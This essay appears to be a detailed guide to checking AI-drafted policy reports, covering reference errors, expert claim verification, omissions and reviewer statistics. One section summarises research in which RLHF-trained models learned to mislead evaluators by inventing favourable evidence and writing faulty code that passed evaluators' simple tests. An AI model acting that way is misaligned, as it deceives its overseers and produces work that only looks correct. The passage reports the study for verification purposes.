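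The policy would probably have failed even if all seven references had been perfect. HealthDay reported that Cooper blocked the changes while ruling that HHS had backed them with studies that appear not to exist, which gives the studies more weight than they have in the opinion. Congress has reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes that already have proof behind them, but HHS itself had written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". An undisputed declaration also stated that no existing curriculum centred on body literacy and met HHS's other new requirements.

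Much of the rest of Cooper's criticism concerns evidence that HHS left out. The notices in effect required every grantee to teach abstinence, but did not address the poor results of programmes that teach only abstinence. One cancellation letter faulted a programme for not warning that birth control may lead to later infertility, although a witness declared that a large body of research contradicts this claim. Both points come from the plaintiffs' witnesses, and the government's lawyers said they could not answer fully at such short notice, so a fuller record could lead to a different conclusion. But a checker would not have discovered either point by confirming all seven references.

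HHS's Teen Pregnancy Prevention Evidence Review once made this kind of checking easier. In a process similar to peer review, it examined studies to identify which programmes had evidence that they worked. An official could compare a proposal with the results instead of searching the literature. The new notice for proven programmes doesn't mention the review.

The ruling also suggests that an agency can't count on fixing its references later. At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the policy than its text supports. Cooper disregarded that reading because courts review only the reasons an agency gave when it made the decision. By the same logic, genuine studies found in August would have come too late to justify notices published in June, although HHS could withdraw the notices and publish better ones.

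This is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the plaintiffs while the case continues. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from putting the policy into effect "pending a final ruling on the merits". He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims has power over them. He also warned that conclusions reached this quickly may not last. As of 16 September 2026, Georgetown Law's list of the main filings in the case showed the two sides arguing over a motion to hold the funds, and no final ruling.

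### How often references fail

Hennepin County v. HHS involves seven references, and other official documents have had similar problems. We can't tell from cases that reach the news how common such problems are, and that includes the case of a report by the accounting firm KPMG. GPTZero analysed the report in June 2026 and judged only 5 of its 45 citations accurate. GPTZero sells detection tools, so it gains from finding bad citations and publicising them. "Not accurate" can also mean anything from a wrong date to an invented study, and the count doesn't separate them. If the count is right, though, even a checker who picked only three of the 45 citations at random would have had a more than 99.9% chance of picking at least one bad one.

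Early chatbots often invented references. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up the works it cited. It had made up 55% of the citations when using GPT-3.5 and 18% when using GPT-4. About a quarter of the real GPT-4 citations had substantial errors in their details. Those models wrote references from memory, and the figures are now out of date.

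A deep research system links to pages that it has found, so it has less occasion to invent a source. It can still attach a real page to a sentence that the page doesn't support. Three studies from 2025 measured this:

- **Medical answers.** Wu and colleagues, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it gave. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.
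- **Research reports.** Du and colleagues, in *DeepResearch Bench*, set deep research systems 100 demanding tasks and had a language model compare statements with the pages they cited. The page supported the statement about 78% of the time for OpenAI's system and about 90% for Perplexity's.
- **Debates and expert questions.** Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. On debate questions the systems also tended to give one-sided answers, which is a failure of choice as well as of support.

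The figures differ partly because the studies' questions differ, and partly because each study used its own standard for how much support is enough. All three relied on language models for much of the judging, which adds errors. The systems tested have since had several successors, and today's are probably better, so the 2025 rates are not a reliable estimate for a draft written this month.

They do give a sense of scale. If 90% of the example draft's citations support their claims, 12 of the 120 do not. At 80% the number is 24, and at 40% it is 72. This doesn't contradict the 1% error rate assumed in the previous section, because a claim that its citation doesn't support may still be true. The system may have got a correct figure from one page and linked to another. The checker can't tell whether the claim is true without looking further, and has to treat it as if it had no citation. At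 ten minutes each, finding proper sources for 24 such claims would add four hours to the 13 hours of checking.

An office with less time can check a sample, but it may miss invented references if the draft has only a few. Suppose it spends half an hour checking that ten of the 60 references, chosen at random, exist and are correctly attributed. If 17 of the 60 are invented, or about two in seven, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one. If only three are invented, the chance is 43%.

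Sampling works the same way for checking whether sources support the claims that cite them. If 24 of the 120 cited claims are unsupported, checking ten at random takes 50 minutes and will find at least one of the 24 about nine times in ten. Finding one is enough to send the draft back to whoever commissioned it. Correcting only what the sample finds isn't enough to publish the draft, because about 22 of the 24 unsupported claims would remain.

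## Checking claims that need expert judgement

Even if all 60 references in the example draft are sound, the 80 claims without a citation still need checking. A search will settle some of them, such as the number of empty homes in the region. The others are conclusions from a body of evidence, and only someone who knows that evidence can judge them.

### What no single source can settle

If a draft says that the evidence from other cities favours rent caps, the checker has to know the studies and weigh them against each other, because no document contains that fact. If it says that a planning reform pushed up rents, official statistics can confirm that rents rose after the reform, but not that the reform caused the rise. A draft may also apply a finding about flats in one large city to a rural county, or drop a qualifier, so that "caps reduced evictions among tenants who stayed put" becomes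 "caps reduce evictions".

Claims that need expert judgement can look ordinary, as the examples of real errors in *DeepFact* show. One AI-written report cited a study of language learners and correctly gave its main correlation, 0.798. But the report said the correlation was between engagement and positive emotions such as hope, and that anxiety reduced participation. The study had measured emotions as a single quantity, without separating positive ones from negative ones. Another report called one method the most promising for scheduling building projects in changing conditions, although recent reviews of the field support no such ranking.

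A claim can match its citation and still be wrong. A third report stated that some researchers train dedicated models to score long texts, and the paper it cited describes an earlier study that way. A human checker looked up the earlier study and found that those researchers had trained no such model. An AI verifier checked only the cited paper and passed the claim.

AI systems seem to be less accurate on claims that need expert judgement than on simpler ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an evaluation of Kosmos, a research system from 2025. In selected Kosmos reports, experts found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that synthesised findings.

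### Turning a paragraph into a list

A checker can't give one verdict on a paragraph that contains four claims. Here is an invented paragraph from the example draft:

> Approvals for new flats have fallen by a third since the 2023 planning reform, and this has pushed up rents. Cities that capped rents kept more tenants in their homes, and a cap would do the same here. Tenants in this region deserve that security.

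The last sentence is a value judgement, so it belongs to a later step. The rest splits into four claims, and a specialist's record of them might look like this:

| Claim | Kind | Importance | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals fell by a third | Single fact | 3 | Contradictory. The regional statistics show a fall of a fifth. |
| The fall pushed up rents | Cause | 4 | Inconclusive. The population grew in the same years, and no study separates the two. |
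| Caps kept more tenants in their homes | Synthesis | 5 | Supported. Five of six studies found this, and the sixth was too small to tell. |
| A cap would do the same here | Generalisation | 5 | Inconclusive. All six studies cover large cities with few empty homes. |

The importance scores follow the scale in *DeepFact*. A claim scores 5 if the main argument fails without it, 4 if it is key evidence for such a claim, 3 if it is useful background, 2 if it is minor context and 1 if it is irrelevant. An office that can't check everything can start with the highest-scoring claims. One of the sampling mixes in *DeepFact* takes 40% of the sample from claims that score 5, 35% from those that score 4, and most of the rest from those that score 3.

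Within each level, *DeepFact* favoured risky claims, meaning those that an automatic checker had marked as unsupported or doubtful. An office without such a checker could treat causal claims, forecasts and words like "always" or "most" as warning signs. Either way, the sample should include some claims that look safe, because an automatic checker that wrongly accepts a claim will also rank it as low risk.

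The verdicts are stricter than in a reference check. To count as supported, a claim needs at least one source that backs every part of it, and no equally credible source may contradict any part. A claim is contradictory if a reliable source refutes it and nothing equally strong supports it. Any other claim is inconclusive, whether the evidence is missing or conflicting.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose a qualifier. If the draft says that caps did not slow building in cities with many empty homes, a careless split produces "caps did not slow building", which the draft never claimed. *DeepFact* avoids this by judging whole sentences and giving each one the verdict of its worst part. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial questions, splits sentences but requires each piece to keep its key qualifiers. For a policy draft, splitting is probably worth the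 extra care, because the drafter needs to know which part of a sentence to fix.

Recording the reason for each verdict takes time, but it lets a second reviewer find the first reviewer's mistakes. *DeepFact* ran its AI verifier on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims labelled by humans, and examined the 29 cases where the verifier disagreed with the label. SciFact includes the evidence for each label, and in 12 of the 29 cases that evidence did not justify the label. Two other collections did not record reasons for individual claims, and many of the disagreements there could not be settled.

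### Twenty hours

Checking the 80 uncited claims takes 20 hours at 15 minutes each. That costs $1,200 at the analyst's rate of $60 an hour, and a specialist may well charge more. Adding the 13 hours for references brings the total for the example draft to 33 hours and $1,980 so far.

The 15-minute figure is an average, and the time needed varies widely between claims. Checking a population figure takes two minutes, while *DeepFact* reports from a pilot that one hard claim could take hours. If eight of the 80 claims took two hours each and the rest took 15 minutes, the total would rise from 20 hours to 34. The 20-hour estimate also leaves out any of the 120 cited claims that need a specialist's opinion as well as a source check.

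Ranking the claims reduces checking time. If 30 of the 80 claims score 4 or 5, checking only those takes seven and a half hours. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the 50 skipped claims would contain 0.5 errors on average, and any error among them should matter less.

The pilot also showed that the choice of specialist matters. People who worked on one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch. A housing economist may therefore not be the right person to check a claim about eviction law. Adding a second checker helped less than hoped, because a checker from slightly outside the field tended to defer to the first. Checkers also became less attentive over long sessions, so 80 claims are too many for one sitting.

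### How often specialists are right

In the main *DeepFact* study, PhD students checked AI-written reports in their own fields, which ranged from public health to control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. They wrote six research questions each, and three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered them. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test had 15 reports, which implies only five students.

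The researchers drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring important and risky ones. The 621 claims included 143 hidden tests. The researchers had confirmed that 23 of these were true and had made the other 120 false by altering sentences from the reports. For example, a study of 245 users of the language app Duolingo had found that persistence was one of the factors linked to better listening scores. The researchers changed the sentence to make persistence the primary factor and to claim that motivation and age mattered little. They also changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The students knew that the list contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

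Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Calling every hidden claim false would have scored 84%, because 120 of them had been falsified. At most 23 of the students' 56 wrong verdicts can have been on true claims, so their main mistake was accepting false ones, which they did between 33 and 56 times. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, which is consistent with the 60% catch rate used earlier for the example draft.

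The researchers then ran an AI verifier on the same claims. Where its verdict differed from a student's, the student read its evidence and decided whether to change their mind. The researchers had not told the students how good the verifier was, only that both it and the students made mistakes. After this round, the students were right on 80.4% of the hidden claims. Two more rounds with stronger verifiers raised this to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

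*DeepFact* also breaks down who corrected or misled whom. The shares match the first round, and the counts below follow from them:

| Student alone | AI verifier | Student afterwards | Hidden claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
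| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

When the verifier was right and the student wrong, the student accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases. When the student was right and the verifier wrong, the student was misled in only 4 of 23, so these students did not simply defer to the verifier. But in 16 of the 28 errors that remained, both had judged the claim wrongly, so the student had no disagreement to investigate.

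The AI's evidence may not explain all of the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%. The students saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group took a second look without AI. In the table, a second look corrected none of the students' mistakes on the 16 claims that the verifier also got wrong. This is some evidence that a second look wasn't enough by itself, but those may have been the hardest claims.

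Each student had about 120 claims to get through, and a specialist with a day for each would surely do better than 60.8%. The mix of hidden claims was also unlike that of a real draft, where most claims are true and a checker can waste a lot of time on false alarms. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, which is too few to measure how often false alarms happen. The altered sentences, like Litvak's planted errors, may also differ from the mistakes that AI systems make unprompted.

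### What the AI's help costs

Building the full *DeepFact* collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim over all four rounds. If the first round took 65.5% of that time, as it did in the 15 test reports, it took about 17 minutes per claim. The 15 minutes assumed for the example draft is therefore realistic, but this kind of checking missed a quarter to a half of the planted errors.

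The later rounds took less time because the students revisited only disputed claims: 361 in the second round, 247 in the third and 182 in the fourth. The second round took about a third as long as the first. At that ratio, having a specialist review an AI verifier's objections would add about six and a half hours to the 20 in the example. All three extra rounds would add about ten and a half hours.

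An office could save some of that time by reviewing only some of the disagreements. In *DeepFact*'s simulation, reviewing half of them in each round still gave a final accuracy of 85.3%, and reviewing a quarter gave 76.2%. *DeepFact* did not test whether specialists could skip the unaided round and start from the AI's evidence. That would save the most time, but a specialist who has not formed an opinion first may be easier to mislead.

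The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and searches the web for relevant documents. It summarises them, then rereads each one to answer detailed questions about the claim. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. When it ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, its verdicts matched the collection's final verdicts 83.4% of the time, and each claim cost $1.16 to check. With the stronger GPT-5, they matched 87.2% of the time.

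Older fact-checking programs, which match claims against short snippets of text, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have done slightly better than any of them. Matching against snippets works badly here because the evidence for such a claim is usually spread across a document.

For the example draft's 80 claims, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $93 and give around 13 wrong verdicts. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the total to $17, or 21 cents per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%. The true accuracy may be somewhat lower than these figures because the verifier helped produce the verdicts it was scored against. In later rounds, the students reviewed its objections and accepted many of them. Newer models are probably better, but an office would still need a specialist to decide which verdicts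 to believe.

### What peer reviewers miss

Journals have relied on unaided experts for much longer, and medical journals have tested them by planting errors in manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise the trials as finding that reviewers catch between a quarter and a third of the errors, and the results of the original trials match that summary.

In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers at a general medical journal. The 221 who replied found two on average, and 16% found none. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the subject, nobody found more than five. In a similar trial published the same year, Baxt and colleagues used a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors. Their 203 reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a kind of error that checking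 the references would also miss.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of the trials, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers, each with nine major errors. On average they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made little difference. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the result, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools several such trials, gives review times of just under two hours per paper from a *BMJ* training trial.

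If three reviewers each catch 29% of the errors, independently of one another, they find 64% between them. In practice they will find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

The students in *DeepFact* did roughly twice as well as these reviewers. The comparison is loose, because the students had different errors to find and were paid to find them. The difference in task probably matters too. A peer reviewer reads a whole manuscript and has to notice that something is wrong, while the students judged one sentence at a time as true or false. If that explains even part of the gap, it is a good reason to split a draft into claims before sending it to an expert.

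Experts also agree more easily on narrow questions. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an average kappa of 0.17 between reviewers of the same manuscript. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated whether sources supported each of 240 claims in AI-written reports on start-ups, and their kappa was 0.75.

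### When training makes errors harder to see

Developers train language models partly by having people rate a model's answers. A second program learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to give answers that score well. If raters can't always tell a right answer from a wrong one, the model may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to read a long passage and decide whether a model had answered a question about it correctly. After the model went through ordinary training, evaluators approved its answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Training on ratings from a widely used source raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%, and training on ratings made for this task raised it from 41.0%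 to 65.1%. In a programming test with a ten-minute limit, the share rose by 18 points.

No one had trained the models to deceive, but after training they picked out or invented favourable evidence and built consistent arguments around subtle errors about cause and effect. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

The evaluators had experience with the kind of task they were judging but only minutes for each answer. The models were also small by 2024 standards, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems. The *DeepFact* students, who had more time and were checking claims in their own fields, gave up a correct verdict in only 4 of 23 cases when the AI was wrong. But the mechanism Wen and colleagues describe doesn't depend on model size. It requires only that the people who rate answers miss some errors, as experts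 still do.

Recent models still overstate what the evidence shows. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how they report whether earlier papers have studied a research question. In one test, the researchers supplied the papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the models' 38 claims that a paper was a close match. The sample is small, so the uncertainty range for the rejection rate runs from 38% to 100%, and the test covers only one type of claim. When the models rechecked their own claims, they withdrew 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

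A checker who skimmed for the overall conclusion would miss many of these errors. In a larger set of 138 overstated matches, between 58% and 90%, depending on the system, were in answers that correctly described the question as still open.

### How many false claims to expect now

In the *DeepFact* sample, 27% of the test claims were unsupported, excluding the sentences falsified on purpose. This is not the rate for a whole report, especially one written today, because the researchers deliberately picked risky claims and the systems date from 2025.

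*AgenticFinBench* reports figures from November 2026 for 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, tested on 230 real requests for financial analysis. Across the combinations, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one such claim. A draft with 200 claims would have a 6% chance of containing any at the lowest claim rate, while at the highest it would contain nearly five on average and almost certainly at least one. The 1% assumed for the example draft lies between these rates, but an office that doesn't know its own system's rate can't tell whether to expect five false claims or none.

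These rates count a claim as hallucinated only if nothing the system retrieved or calculated supports it and outside evidence refutes it. They exclude false figures copied faithfully from a bad web page and claims that nobody can confirm or refute. The total share of false claims is therefore higher. Requiring outside refutation is still justified, because without it between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been true.

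Average quality scores fell from 89 out of 100 on simple look-ups to 79 on the most complex tasks. The systems had trouble explaining how events affect profits or share prices, comparing figures on a consistent basis and justifying their conclusions. Anyone drafting a housing policy has to do the same things with rents and building costs.

In *DealsFlow*, human reviewers found that the sources fully supported 84.2% of the 240 cited claims and at least partly supported 93.3%. At the same rate, about 19 of the example draft's 120 cited claims would lack full support. Of the 20 reports, 14 needed correcting. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down a claim that went further than its evidence, 8 removed or replaced claims that had no support, and 3 repaired a citation. The other 6 added important issues that the reports had not mentioned, which the reviewers could not have found by checking the reports'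 claims one at a time.

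## Finding what the draft leaves out

After 33 hours of checking references and claims, the office knows how far it can trust the sentences in the example draft, but it knows almost nothing about what is missing from it.

### Nothing to point at

A checker who goes through a draft line by line will at least read any wrong figure and can look it up, but they will notice a missing figure only if they already know it belongs there. That knowledge comes from outside the draft, and collecting it takes most of the time.

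In tests where researchers plant both kinds of flaw, AI checkers detect false or added statements more reliably than omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in notes of medical consultations, then had language models score each note against the transcript. The models scored notes with an added or altered fact below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with a fact removed, the figure was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI reviewers of drafted answer keys, who caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries and 10% to 15% of the missing ones.

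In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did much better at spotting removed text when the researchers left a placeholder where it had been. Placeholders don't help with a real draft, because whoever inserts one must already know where the gap is.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for planted errors. But a doctor already knows roughly what such a message should cover, while an official checking a forty-page housing policy often doesn't know what the policy should cover. For human checkers, the extra work of finding omissions is probably more in learning what a draft should include than in noticing what is missing.

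### Writing the list first

The checker lists what the draft has to contain before opening it, then looks for each item, because a specific question, such as whether the draft gives the cost over ten years, is much easier to answer than whether anything is missing.

Some items come from the commission and any law that sets out what the policy must address. Others come from sources such as the main studies, the official statistics and earlier policies on the same question. The rest come from consultation responses or a few phone calls with people the policy would affect, such as tenants, landlords and builders. At this stage the checker looks only at whether the draft includes these people's concerns. The check on values covers whether it treats them fairly.

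A checker who reads a well-organised draft before listing what it should contain will tend to list what it already covers. In Fox and colleagues' more successful system, one model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another step then marks each fact as present or absent. On omissions, this system scored the flawed note lower 79% of the time, compared with 53% to 65% for the best ordinary judge on the same notes. Having a list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and giving a definite verdict on every item accounted for the rest. If people work the same way, a checker who writes a good list but then skims the draft instead of judging each item loses most of the benefit.

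Even with a list, the best AI method found only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of AI note-taking products, concludes that finding omissions is still mainly a job for human reviewers.

Part of a marked list for the example draft might look like this:

| Required content | Where the item comes from | Mark | Reason |
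|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the region over ten years | Mandate | Partial | The draft gives the first year only. |
| Who would enforce a rent cap | Mandate | Present | Page 31 names the housing inspectorate. |
| Effect of caps on new building | Research | Absent | No section or reference deals with it. |
| Comparison with two named regions of similar size | Earlier policies | Absent | The draft uses the national average instead. |
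| Position of tenants who sublet | Tenants' groups | Absent | A search for "sublet" and "lodger" finds nothing. |

A hurried checker might accept a national average as a comparison, so it helps if the list states in advance what doesn't count. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in checklists for financial reports, which give no credit for a comparison with the industry average if the item asks for named competitors.

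The checker has to search the whole draft before marking an item absent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes 37 cases in which AI reviewers of scientific papers said something was missing when the paper stated it, sometimes in an unlabeled section. A checker can also easily overlook a real omission. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, omissions were hardest to detect when the fact survived in another part of the note. An omission in a policy draft can be hard to spot for the same reason, such as when the summary mentions a ten-year cost that the body never works out.

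### Who writes the checklist

Researchers now score deep research reports in much the same way, so their tests show how people make such lists and how much it matters who writes them. Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, proposed testing completeness with "nuggets", questions and answers that any good report on the subject must contain. The tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow that idea but draw their items from different sources. *DRBench Pro* (2026) mentions expert reports, Wikipedia, criteria generated by a model and maps of published research.

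Some tests use checklists written by experts. For *LifeSearch* (2026), the experts who refined each task also wrote about 20 checklist items for it. ResearchRubrics has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts, about 26 each, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). For *Thomson* (2026), the person who wrote each question researched it first, then wrote a list that another professional could apply without knowing the niche. An office could save money by having a specialist write a list to that standard and a generalist do the marking.

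Other tests take their items from documents that experts have already written. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which draws on survey articles and has about 7.5 items per question. DeepResearch Bench II takes its items from one expert article per task. Software did the first extraction, but experts still spent more than 400 hours reviewing the 9,430 items, an average of at least two and a half minutes each. In the original DeepResearch Bench, a language model generates the criteria. This is the cheapest method, but a model that omits a topic from a draft may well omit it from the checklist too.

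Wang and colleagues measured how much a list based on one expert's report misses. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as reports on oil and gas producers. For each type, they identified the questions that experts repeatedly answer. A typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79% on average, and ten covered 96%.

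They then rescored reports by ten AI systems, using only the questions that the expert report behind each task had addressed. The scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking of the systems changed. So a list copied from one good housing policy would probably make the example draft look more complete than it is. Reading ten earlier policies takes much longer, but the office can reuse the resulting list for every later housing draft.

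Ten reports cover 96% of what the whole collection contains, but the collection itself may leave out things that matter. If every earlier housing policy left out people who sublet, a list built from those policies will leave them out too. Asking the people affected as well can reveal such gaps.

### Covering a topic without its content

A checklist that only requires a draft to "cover costs" is too easy to satisfy. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 121 situation reports by professionals with 261 by AI models. Situation reports are dated briefings that humanitarian organisations issue during a disaster, and these covered two hurricanes, a cyclone, an earthquake and a flood. Kumar used a language model to derive 15 kinds of content, such as casualties, shelter and funding, from the professional reports on Cyclone Idai. AI judges marked each kind as present (1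 point), partial (half a point) or absent (0), and a report's score is the average.

On Cyclone Idai, the best AI arrangement scored 0.827 and the professionals scored 0.821. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.852), and three other AI judges scored the professionals higher. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which lowered the scores of long professional ones. Even so, a reader who judged completeness by the topics covered would have found the best AI drafts about as complete as the professionals' reports.

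In the three disasters with the most data, however, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. They reproduced a larger share of the figures on deaths, injuries and missing people, from 12.5% for Hurricane Maria to 52.1% for Hurricane Irma. In all five disasters, the AI reports were also less likely than the professional ones to state their date, issuing organisation and update number.

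Most of this gap arises because the AI models had only English-language social media posts to work from, at most 400 from each day. Between 14.3% and 19.6% of the official figures matched a number somewhere in that day's posts, and even that overstates how many the posts contained, because 21 of the 25 matches that Kumar inspected were coincidences. A better model reading the same posts would also have missed most of the official figures.

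For the example draft, an item should therefore read "the ten-year cost, with its source and date" instead of "costs". The checker should also find out which sources the drafting system could open. If it had no access to the region's housing database or to subscription journals, the checker can predict many of the omissions before reading the draft.

### How much long AI reports leave out

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 19 August 2025) compared AI summaries of local government meetings with summaries written by people. The team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full transcripts and minutes of meetings in three US communities. Each system wrote short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500, five times for each of six prompts.

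All the systems except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the people did, with more facts and almost no inventions. But the long AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones. Less than 1% of ChatGPT-4o's facts were invented or wrong, so an accuracy check would have found very little. A long summary took a person three to four hours and an AI system about a minute. That difference is part of the verification gap, because the team needed the human summaries to discover that the AI ones were incomplete.

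The models CJR tested are now old. Wang and colleagues more recently scored ten current models, each of which searched the web and wrote financial research reports on 98 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest for completeness, at 59.5 out of 100, and the lowest score was 49.4. A second, stricter AI judge gave scores between 42.2 and 50.6. These results don't show that AI has failed to improve since 2025, because researching a company from scratch is harder than summarising a transcript. They also don't show that AI is worse than a human expert, since a typical expert report addressed only 54% of the questions on the full list. That figure is not directly comparable with the AI scores, which count detailed checks within each question.

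All ten systems did better on questions that most experts address than on less routine ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1 on the common questions and 54.2 on the others. A checker with little time may therefore get more from checking the unusual items on a list, such as the effect of a cap on people who sublet, than the ones that every housing policy includes.

Making a draft longer doesn't make up for missing content. When Wang and colleagues padded reports with 40% more text on unrelated subjects, the scores did not rise detectably. When they deleted the passages that answered one question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21.

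### Looking for contrary evidence

A checklist contains only what its author knew or collected, and contrary evidence is the easiest thing to leave out. The draft's own references may all favour its argument, so the checker has to search separately. The checker starts with the 24 recommendations and the claims the main argument depends on. For each important one, the checker writes down the opposite, such as "rent caps reduce building", and looks for studies that found it. The quickest way to find them is to read recent reviews of the field, then papers that cite and criticise the draft's main sources. The checker can reasonably stop when new searches mostly return studies they have already seen.

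This kind of search would have turned up the poor results of abstinence-only programmes, which the HHS notices on teen pregnancy did not address.

Software can help, but relying on one tool is risky. CJR's team also gave five AI literature tools four award-winning academic papers and asked for related work. Most found fewer than 6% of the papers the originals cited, and often none, although Semantic Scholar matched about half in one test. The tools also disagreed, and most gave different results a few days later. Today's systems are probably better. An office can test its own tool by asking for the literature on a question that one of its specialists knows well.

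### Eight hours

The example budget allows two reviewers four hours each. Each spends an hour on the list, an hour and a half reading and marking the draft, and an hour and a half looking for contrary evidence. The experts who reviewed items for DeepResearch Bench II got through about 25 an hour, but they started from a list that software had drafted. A reviewer who starts from nothing will need longer the first time.

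The eight hours cost $480 at $60 an hour, which brings the total for the example draft to 41 hours and $2,460.

Two reviewers who work separately will find more omissions than one, and their results can be used to estimate how many both missed. They also cost twice as much.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 omissions and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16. The method that *Right or Wrong?* borrows from animal counts gives an estimate of the total, and Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derives the same formula for misprints. Call the unknown total M, and let the two reviewers notice any given omission with probabilities p and q. If the actual counts are close to the expected ones, then

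M × p = 12, M × q = 10 and M × p × q = 6

Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third removes p and q:

M = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

About four omissions therefore remain unseen. The formula can be biased when the counts are this small. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a corrected version by the statistician Chapman for inspections by two people. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

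The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared omissions, and deciding what counts as shared takes judgement. One reviewer may write "no effect on small landlords" where the other writes "ignores landlords who would sell". Here is what happens if they count one match more or fewer:

| Omissions on both lists | Found by at least one reviewer | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
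| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, so each has to write a separate list and keep it private until both have finished. It also assumes that they judge the same draft by the same standard, and that all omissions are equally easy to find.

That last assumption is almost never true, and when it fails the estimate is usually too low. Suppose the six shared omissions are so obvious that any reviewer would spot them. Beyond those, one reviewer found six omissions and the other found four, with no overlap. If the draft had 40 of these harder omissions, two reviewers who found six and four of them would have none in common about half the time. The draft would then have 46 omissions, 30 of them unseen, but the formula would still estimate 20, with four unseen. Tierney warned about models of proofreading for the same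 reason.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one reviewer looks mainly for legal gaps and the other for economic ones, so they share few findings. Choosing two reviewers with the same training is a poor fix, because both would miss what their profession tends to overlook.

Researchers at Bell Labs first used capture-recapture on inspections of software requirements and designs in the early 1990s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tests it on inspections by software professionals at NASA of requirements documents with known defects. Two of the documents were 16 and 17 pages long, with 27 and 29 defects. The estimates of the total number of defects were mostly too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the formula was accurate enough. With four or five inspectors, the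 better versions were typically off by 5% to 16%.

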